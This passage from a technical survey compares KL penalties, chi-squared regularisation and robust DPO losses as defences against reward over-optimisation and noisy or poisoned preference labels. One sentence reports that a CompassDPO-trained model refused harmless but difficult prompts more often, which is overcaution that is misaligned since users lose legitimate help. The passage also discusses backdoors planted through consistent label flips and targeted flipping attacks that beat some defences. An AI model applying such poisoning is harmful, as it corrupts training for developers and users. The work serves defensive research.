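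Yang, Zhu and colleagues did not vary β. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems with a KL coefficient of 0.001, which even by their own formula would lower the critical share in the example by only about 0.1 percentage points. With active noise, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 38.2% when 10% of problems were mismarked to 35.0% when 70% were. At 90%, the score was 21.7%, below the model's 24.8% before this training.

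The length of training mattered too. When half the answer key was wrong, the model's accuracy on problems with wrong entries at first rose almost as fast as on the others, and fell behind only later. The researchers used this early progress to correct the key. They replaced an entry with the model's most common answer when that answer had stayed the same over time and was becoming more frequent. This raised the average benchmark score under active noise by 3.9 points.

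## Evidence from reward over-optimisation

A reward model makes mistakes even when every label is correct, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. Training a policy against the reward model favours responses that the model overrates, and past some point the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Over-optimisation and contamination both cause harm through errors in the reward, so experiments on over-optimisation can show whether the KL penalty does anything that early stopping would not.

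### The penalty and early stopping

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by splitting their preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed well for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model the policies were trained against gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. This test misses any error that both halves share, such as a backdoor spread evenly through the data.

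They also noticed that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence early in training. The same relationship holds for the exact optimum when the penalty is strong, because its gain in reward is about $\mathrm{Var}[r]/\beta$ and its KL divergence is about $\mathrm{Var}[r]/(2\beta^2)$.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could measure true quality directly because they replaced the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher, so the data contained no label noise. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy against them with PPO, and tracked the gold score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

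$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with fitted constants $a$ and $b$. The gain rises, peaks and then falls. By this formula, it is back to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Four passes through the same data gave no improvement over one, whereas four times as much data helped substantially.

Those runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various sizes, the learned reward at a given KL divergence rose, but the gold reward did not measurably improve. The gold reward only levelled off earlier with the penalty, which they compare to early stopping. The learned reward rose because the exact optimum of the penalised objective has the highest learned reward of any policy at its distance from the reference.

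If this result holds generally, each value of β leads to a point on a curve that an unpenalised run also passes through. A developer could then save checkpoints from an unpenalised run and choose one, which would give the same protection as a larger β and lose the same amount of useful learning. The two methods could still differ when bad labels inflate the rewards, because stopping at a measured KL divergence sets a hard limit and a fixed β does not. But a low average divergence does not rule out a backdoor. A policy that has moved 20 nats on 1% of prompts, and nowhere else, has an average divergence of only 0.2 nats.

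Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO itself also penalises moving away from a recent version of the policy. This penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues do not know why. How a policy reaches a given reward can also matter, as the earlier comparison between resetting the reference policy and lowering β showed.

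Their analysis also suggests which errors make true reward fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra unit of learned reward then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a unit of true reward:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. True reward rises more slowly than it would without noise, but it never falls. The researchers therefore attribute most of the decline to errors that grow as the policy leaves the training data, such as a rule that longer answers are always better. If they are right, purely random noise gives little reason to stop early or raise β. This fits Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding that a larger β did not reduce the damage from noisy labels.

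### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also over-optimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. Runs with a small β peaked after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference policy.

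The formula from the PPO experiments also fitted these win rates, both for final models and for checkpoints from partway through training. This is consistent with β and stopping time moving a model along the same curve, but the researchers did not test whether β matters at a fixed KL divergence. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β and over-optimised less, as one would expect from its bounded margin. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately.

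Choosing when to stop training is difficult because neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward tracked the win rate for DPO. A developer therefore needs an outside measure of quality, but that measure would not reveal an attacker's backdoor if it never included the trigger.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that answer length explained more of the implicit reward at smaller KL divergences. They suggest that a model tightly constrained by the KL penalty relies more on simple features. If so, a large β might be less effective against an attack that favours long answers, such as RankPoison, than against one that needs the model to learn something complicated. These experiments did not test this with poisoned data.

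### When reward errors have heavy tails

The KL penalty can also fail completely, at least in theory. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers learned rewards with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. The proof builds a policy that exploits the tail:

1. Pick a high threshold $t$, and let $q$ be the probability that the reference policy's response has a learned reward above it.
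2. Raise the total probability of those responses to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities, and scale down everything else to make room.
3. The average learned reward rises by at least about $c$, because a fraction $c/t$ of responses now score above $t$.
4. The KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/q)$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases.

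Suppose $q = 1/t^3$ and $c = 10$. At a threshold of $t$ = 1,000, the policy gains at least about 10 units of learned reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At $t$ = 1,000,000, the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, $q = e^{-t}$, the same gain requires nearly 10 nats however high the threshold.

If the extreme scores come from errors and the true reward has a light tail, the average true reward stays close to the reference policy's. No positive β rules out such a policy, because $c$ can be arbitrarily large, but training may never find it. In the example with $t$ = 1,000, the reference policy gives an overrated response once in a billion answers, so reinforcement learning would almost never sample one to reinforce. The paper acknowledges that the outcome depends on training dynamics and notes that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

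The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. If the true reward has no upper limit, its average under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, so a penalty is unnecessary. This requires independence. For example, suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution and the reward model errs only on responses within one standard deviation of the average. If those errors are large enough, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses that the reward model overrates.

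To find out which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on random text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that Starling overrated. A policy that produced the best example from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Heavy tails therefore do not seem to explain ordinary over-optimisation, and the researchers suspect that it comes from errors that depend on true quality. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and neither model was known to have been trained on poisoned data.

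### Chi-squared regularisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. They add a penalty on the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

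The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is about 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence is about 50.

The chi-squared divergence also limits how much a policy can gain from reward errors. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to $\pi$ raises the average error δ by at most $\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta]}$. If the errors have finite variance under the reference policy, a policy with a tiny chi-squared divergence can therefore gain little from them. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference has a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000.

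Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which penalises the χ²-divergence as well as the KL divergence. If rewards have range $R$, the optimal policy can make a response at most $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, compared with up to $\exp(R/\beta)$ times under the KL penalty alone. In the earlier example, contamination overrated a one-in-a-million set of responses by 10, and at β = 0.5 the KL-regularised policy gave one of them 99.8% of the time. With the extra penalty, the policy gives one of them at most 21 times in a million.

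The same cap also limits good responses that the reference policy rarely gives. It doesn't protect against an attacker who promotes a behaviour the model already shows 10% of the time, since a factor of 21 is more than enough to make that behaviour near-certain.

The guarantee for χPO has a form similar to the earlier reward-loss bound. Up to constants, the true reward lost relative to a comparison policy $\pi_c$ is at most

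$$s\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\left[\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

where $s$ is the typical error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. The best β is $s/\sqrt{C}$, which makes the whole bound proportional to $s\sqrt{C}$. The data therefore need to cover only the comparison policy, while guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. Developers still have to tune β without knowing $C$.

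Huang and colleagues also claim that no β gives DPO a comparable result. In their illustration, the reference policy gives a safe answer with reward 0.5 half the time, and two rare answers, one excellent and one bad, with probability $1/(2n)$ each. A dataset of $n$ pairs has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare answer, and the learned rewards of the two can then be swapped. When that happens with $n$ = 10,000, the optimal DPO policy gives the bad answer 69% of the time at β = 0.05, but the safe answer 98% of the time at β = 0.1. A well-chosen β therefore works in this example, but the claim about every β depends on a more elaborate construction in their appendix.

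They compared the methods on Reddit summaries with Pythia-1B. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The larger β and fewer epochs both helped DPO a great deal. The two methods' best results are too close to distinguish, so χPO's advantage is that a poor choice of β or training length does less harm. Part of that advantage may simply come from a stronger penalty, because χPO stays closer to the reference policy at the same β.

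### Chi-squared regularisation with corrupted labels

In *SquareχPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to handle wrong labels. They keep the chi-squared penalty but replace the logistic loss with $(p - z)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins and $z$ is 1 if that response is labelled the winner and 0 otherwise. A single wrong label can add at most 1 to this loss, but it can add an unlimited amount to the logistic loss.

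The squared loss also reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. A label with a predicted probability of 1% has about twice as much influence on the reward gap as a 50% label under the logistic loss, but less than a tenth as much under the squared loss. As with Hölder-DPO, this also reduces the influence of correct labels when the model is confidently wrong.

Their theorem covers Huber contamination of the labels at rate ε. With a suitable β, the loss of true reward is at most a constant times

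$$e^{2R_{\max}}\,\frac{V_{\max}}{R_{\max}}\,\sqrt{C}\,\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest true reward, $V_{\max}$ limits the implicit reward gaps and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. More data shrinks the first term in the brackets but not the second. Unlike the earlier DPO bound, this one measures plain true reward, so it includes what the penalty costs.

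The bound is still weak. With $R_{\max} = 1$, its leading factor is at least 7.4, so ignoring the unspecified constant, 1% contamination gives a bound of at least 0.74 when the largest possible loss is 1. The Huber contamination model also excludes an attacker who chooses which pairs to flip.

In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT2-large on 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial decisions, with 10% corruption and a further 38% chance of a random flip for privacy. The new loss raised the win rate against the starting model from 64.2% to 67.0% when corruption came before the privacy flips, and from 59.8% to 60.0% when it came after. Both versions used the chi-squared penalty, so the comparison tests the loss, not the choice of divergence.

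### How far to optimise with a given amount of data

The amount of preference data limits how far optimisation can usefully go. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived how this limit grows. In their model, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. A policy within $K$ nats of the reference can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about any others, so the gain also cannot exceed roughly the expected maximum of $2M$ such variables. Together, the two limits make the achievable gain proportional to

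$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, increasing by 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy's divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, which equals $\log M$ when $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2\log M}$. This value of β is 0.28σ for 600 comparisons and 0.20σ for 300,000. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, 500 times as much data justifies lowering β by less than a third.

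The researchers tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99, though $\log M$ fitted nearly as well.

They then repeated the test for the two smaller reward models using noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. The same pattern held, with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 to 0.96. However, they drew the noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so errors fell mostly on pairs with similar rewards and matched what the logistic loss assumes. An attacker who flipped a third of the labels could do far more damage. The fits also describe only how high the gold reward peaks, so they don't show whether noise changes the best β.

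Aouad and colleagues picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled responses, or reweighted the samples by the formula for the exact KL-regularised optimum, without training any policies. The two methods gave the same scaling, but reweighting 8,192 samples cannot move a policy more than 9 nats, whereas Bai and colleagues reached 100 nats. The study therefore supports limiting optimisation when data are scarce, but it did not test whether a KL penalty during training does this better than early stopping.

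## Robust losses compared with tuning β

Raising β weakens learning from every pair, whether its label is right or wrong. Robust losses leave β unchanged and adjust how much each pair contributes to training. This could limit the harm from wrong labels while keeping more of the benefit from correct ones. Some of these losses apply one correction to every pair, while others use the model's margins to identify pairs that may be mislabeled.

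### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Let $z = \beta\Delta$ be the β-scaled margin of a pair as labelled, and let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ be its DPO loss. If somebody reversed the label, the loss would be $\ell(-z)$. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing, a weighted average of the two:

$$(1-c)\,\ell(z) + c\,\ell(-z)$$

where $c$ is the assumed flip rate. The robust DPO (rDPO) of Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) subtracts the reversed loss instead and rescales:

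$$\frac{(1-c)\,\ell(z) - c\,\ell(-z)}{1-2c}$$

The cDPO loss is the expected loss on a pair if its label flipped with probability $c$. Smoothing therefore acts like adding random flips to the data, which weakens the learned preferences much as a larger β does. rDPO instead corrects for flips already in the data. If labels flip at random at rate $c$, the reversed terms cancel on average and leave the clean loss. With enough data, rDPO recovers the right gap for both close and clear pairs, which no single change of β can do.

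The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-z)$ under DPO, $\sigma(-z) - c$ under cDPO and $\sigma(-z) + c/(1-2c)$ under rDPO. The table gives the weights of a correct label and a flipped label, and the average push towards the right response, when β = 0.1, the model favours the right response by 20 nats, and 20% of labels are flipped.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
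| DPO, clean data | 0.12 | – | 0.12 |
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| cDPO, $c$ = 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO, $c$ = 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 |

rDPO gives the flipped label *more* weight than DPO does. It restores the clean gradient only because it also gives extra weight to the correct labels, which outnumber the flipped ones four to one. cDPO gives the flipped label less weight, but it also pulls back the margin on a correctly labelled pair once that margin passes $\log((1-c)/c)/\beta$, or 13.9 nats here.

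This finite target makes cDPO safer than rDPO against a backdoor, where the planted labels all agree. Under cDPO, as under IPO, the margin on a planted pair eventually stops growing, and it stops sooner when β is larger. Under rDPO, the weight never falls below $c/(1-2c)$, so the margin keeps growing in proportion to training time. In the earlier single-pair example with β = 0.1 and $kT$ = 10,000, the rDPO margin would exceed 333 nats, compared with 46 under DPO.

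Both methods also need a value for the flip rate. If the true rate is 10% and a developer assumes 20%, rDPO learns a reward gap of 1.44 where the true gap is 1. Under the same assumption, its loss has no finite optimum on any pair where at least 87.5% of people prefer the same response. The true rate is hard to know in practice, and the error rate of HH-RLHF, for example, is uncertain.

### Discounting implausible labels

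A different approach is to use a redescending loss, which gives a label less weight as the model finds it less plausible. Fujisawa and colleagues show that DPO, cDPO and rDPO are not redescending. As the model's preference against a label grows, the label's weight approaches 1 under DPO, $1-c$ under cDPO and $(1-c)/(1-2c)$ under rDPO.

They reach the same conclusion about Dr. DPO, but this appears to be a mistake, because Dr. DPO's gradient multiplies each pair's weight by $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}$, which does go to zero for implausible labels.

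Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, has nearly the same factor. It replaces the KL divergence that DPO implicitly minimises between the data and the model with a divergence taken from robust statistics. In the influence function, this change multiplies the DPO gradient by $\sigma(z)^\gamma$, where $\sigma(z)$ is the probability the model gives to the label. At the default γ = 2, the influence weight of the flipped label in the table falls from 0.88 to 0.013, while the correct label's falls from 0.12 to 0.09. If the model favours the right response by 50 nats, the flipped label's weight is only 0.00004.

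The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues use in training is, for each pair,

$$-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(z)^\gamma + \gamma\,\sigma(z)^{1+\gamma}$$

It approximates one term of the divergence with an average over the data, which adds another factor of $\sigma(-z)$ to the gradient. With γ = 2, the correct and flipped labels in the example have equal weight, whereas DPO gives the flipped label 7.4 times as much weight as the correct one.

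β still matters, because it sets how much disagreement makes a label implausible. For $\sigma(z)^2$ to fall to a tenth of its value on a neutral pair, the model must favour the other response by 17 nats at β = 0.1, but by only 1.7 nats at β = 1. A larger β therefore makes Hölder-DPO discount labels sooner, including correct labels that the model has wrong.

The method also assumes tail contamination, meaning that a model that has learned the clean data gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. This is reasonable when the flips fall on pairs where one response is clearly better. But on a pair where 73% of people prefer one response, an accurate model gives the flipped label a probability of 27%, so the factor is 0.07 for the flipped label and only 0.53 for the correct one. Honest mistakes fall mostly on pairs like this. A consistent backdoor causes the same problem as it does for Dr.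 DPO, because the model gives the planted labels a higher probability as it learns them.

When labels were flipped at random in the film-review test, Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. Fujisawa and colleagues also randomly flipped 40% of the training labels in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers.

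| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Part of Hölder-DPO's advantage over Dr. DPO may come from the strength of the factor, since Dr. DPO's default β′ = 1 corresponds to γ = 1. In the film-review test with 40% flips, raising γ from 1 to 2 increased Hölder-DPO's average reward from 0.90 to 0.94.

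A model trained with Hölder-DPO can also be used to filter out suspected mislabels. Ordinary DPO trained on HH-RLHF data filtered this way did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

### Dropping the pairs where a flip would matter most

Yang and colleagues propose defences based on how much damage flipping each label could do, rather than on guesses about which labels are wrong. Flipping the label of pair $i$ shifts the gradient by $\beta v_i$, so the size of that shift, $\beta\|v_i\|$, measures the potential damage. A defender can compute this size before training because it is the same whether or not the label has already been flipped.

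Trim-K drops the $K$ pairs with the largest scores, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. If $\delta$ is the largest remaining score and $N$ the number of pairs, the surviving flips can change the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$. β multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't affect which pairs Trim-K drops. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives the highest-scoring ones less weight. Either version can add the earlier quadratic penalty, which pulls the policy's parameters towards those of the reference.

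The main test flipped 30% of 160,000 pairs from SHP in three ways: at random, by largest score (a top-impact attack), and with the greedy targeted attack. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns from clean data, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt.

| Method | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
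| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Trim-K's best result, 0.018, comes from an ideal case in which the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the defence drops, so no flipped pairs remained. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and the result is the same on clean data if the defender wrongly expects 48,000 flips. Soft-Trim-K's result there is 0.007. The quadratic penalty does worse, at 0.069 on clean data even with nothing dropped.

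Against the targeted attack, only 42% of the flipped pairs were among those with the largest scores, and Trim-K alone did worse than no defence. Adding the penalty reduced the divergence to 0.1176, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.1296. More than nine-tenths of the improvement over DPO therefore came from the penalty, which restrains all learning much as a larger β would, and the rest came from trimming. Choosing which pairs to drop helped a little, since dropping the same number at random gave about 0.127.

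Choosing $K$ is also difficult. In a smaller test with 20% targeted flips, Yang and colleagues picked $K$ by comparing each result with the policy trained on clean data, which a real defender would not have. For Trim-K without the penalty, dropping nothing was the best choice in eight of nine runs.

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack. Its correction multiplies the gradient shift from each flip by $1/(1-2c)$, or 2.5 at the 30% rate that the researchers gave it. Random flips still cancel on average, but flips that all serve one purpose add up. Dr. DPO probably failed for another reason: once the model begins to fit the planted labels, the correct labels that oppose them look implausible and lose weight.

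### Reversing suspect labels during training

Two methods from 2026 partly train on the reverse of a suspicious label rather than only discounting it. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) waits until 30% of training has passed, then finds the few pairs in each batch whose labels the model most strongly contradicts. For these pairs, it mixes the reversed loss into the ordinary one, with an average mixing weight of at most 0.3 across the batch. It also partly caps the largest 30% of losses so that a few hard or mislabelled pairs cannot dominate an update.

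The model was Pythia-2.8B, trained on about 26,900 safety comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with up to 30% of labels flipped at random. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4.1 mini judged safer than the preferred answer in the dataset. The unsafe rate comes from a separate safety classifier.

| Loss | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe rate, no added flips | Unsafe rate, 30% flips |
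|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO led at every flip rate. Its win rate was 15.7 points above DPO's with no added flips and 13.3 points above with 30%, so most of its advantage came from something other than resistance to the added noise. DPO had barely improved on the untrained model's win rate of 40.2%, which suggests that one epoch at this β and learning rate was too little training for it. Although CompassDPO gave safer answers, it also refused harmless but difficult prompts more often than DPO did in a test on Llama-3.2-3B.

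*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts pairs into clean, flipped or tied. It standardises each pair's margin against a running average and converts the result into weights on three losses. A high margin gives more weight to the ordinary loss, a low margin to the reversed loss, and a margin near the average to a loss that discourages a large margin in either direction. The corrections begin after a warm-up and are stronger when one state clearly dominates.

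Qwen2.5-7B was trained with PLC-DPO and with DPO on the same corrupted data from two datasets. A reward model judged the answers, and a 50% win rate for PLC-DPO means it had no advantage over DPO.

| Random flips | Nectar-60k | ORPO-mix-40k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| 20% | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| 30% | 72.3% | 69.5% |

This is clearer evidence of robustness, because PLC-DPO's advantage appears only as the labels get worse. ROPO, an earlier method that combines filtering with a noise-aware loss, did almost as well at 30% flips, with 69.3% and 68.7%. On UltraFeedback, though, PLC-DPO averaged 60.7% across three models without any added flips, so its gains don't come only from handling random flips.

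In another test, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with PLC-DPO and Dr. DPO on data with flipped preference labels, and compared each with DPO trained on clean data. At a 30% flip rate, PLC-DPO won on 61.9% of the Vicuna prompts and Dr. DPO on 33.8%. That benchmark has only 80 prompts, and PLC-DPO's win rate on it had a standard deviation of 7 points across three training seeds.

Reversing preferences seems to help more than only reducing the weight of uncertain pairs. In tests with the smaller Qwen model and no added flips, the full method had an average win rate of 59.0%, compared with 51.6% without the flipped state and 53.4% when it only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs. But the method is far from exactly separating flipped pairs from the rest. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight on the flipped state was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others.

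Both methods depend on the model learning mostly correct preferences before the corrections begin. Without the warm-up and the confidence check, PLC-DPO's average win rate fell to 48.9%, below that of ordinary DPO. Random flips leave most labels correct, so the model learns mostly correct preferences early in training. A consistent backdoor could instead produce large margins in favour of the planted labels, and then neither method would reverse them.

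### A penalty for the worst-case annotator

In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) consider training in which annotators compare responses written by the current policy. They assume that the annotators' preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by up to ρ on every comparison, and minimise the worst-case loss within that range.

The worst case has a simple form. Reversing a label changes the DPO loss by $\ell(-z) - \ell(z) = z$. Shifting the preference probability by ρ can therefore raise a pair's expected loss by at most $\rho|z|$, so the robust loss is the ordinary loss plus

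$$\rho\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big]$$

where the average runs over pairs of responses from the current policy. The penalty is proportional to β, but this does not mean that a larger β gives extra protection. The ordinary loss also depends on βΔ, so if we hold the pairs fixed, the best value of βΔ is the same at every β.

When a share $p > 1/2$ of annotators prefer one response in a pair, ordinary DPO sets $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$ and the robust loss sets it to $p - \rho$. For $p$ = 75% and ρ = 0.1, the optimal margin at β = 0.1 falls from 11 nats to 6.2. At the same ρ, if $p$ is between 40% and 60%, the optimal margin is zero, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Like β, the penalty restrains learning on all pairs, but it removes weak preferences altogether and only shrinks strong ones. Li and colleagues prove that their training algorithm converges to an approximately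 stationary point, but this does not establish whether the penalty works better than a larger β.

### The missing comparison with a tuned β

A robust loss improves on tuning β only if it beats ordinary DPO at the best β for the same data. None of the experiments above established this.

| Comparison | Contamination | β for ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Random flips, up to 40% | 0.1 |
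| Yang and colleagues | Random and chosen flips, 30% in the main test | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Random flips, up to 30% | 0.1 |
| Cho and colleagues | Random flips, up to 30% | One fixed recipe |

In each case, the gain over a well-chosen β is unknown and could be much smaller than the reported gain. In the summarisation experiment of Huang and colleagues, cutting β tenfold lowered DPO's win rate by more than any win-rate gap in the tables above. The best β may also change with the flip rate, but theory does not establish whether it rises or falls.

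Dr. DPO beat DPO at every β that Wu and colleagues tried, so tuning β within that range would not have made DPO perform as well. This is the best available evidence that reweighting helps beyond tuning β. However, Wu and colleagues flipped the preference labels at random, and Dr. DPO did far worse than ordinary DPO in the targeted attack by Yang and colleagues.
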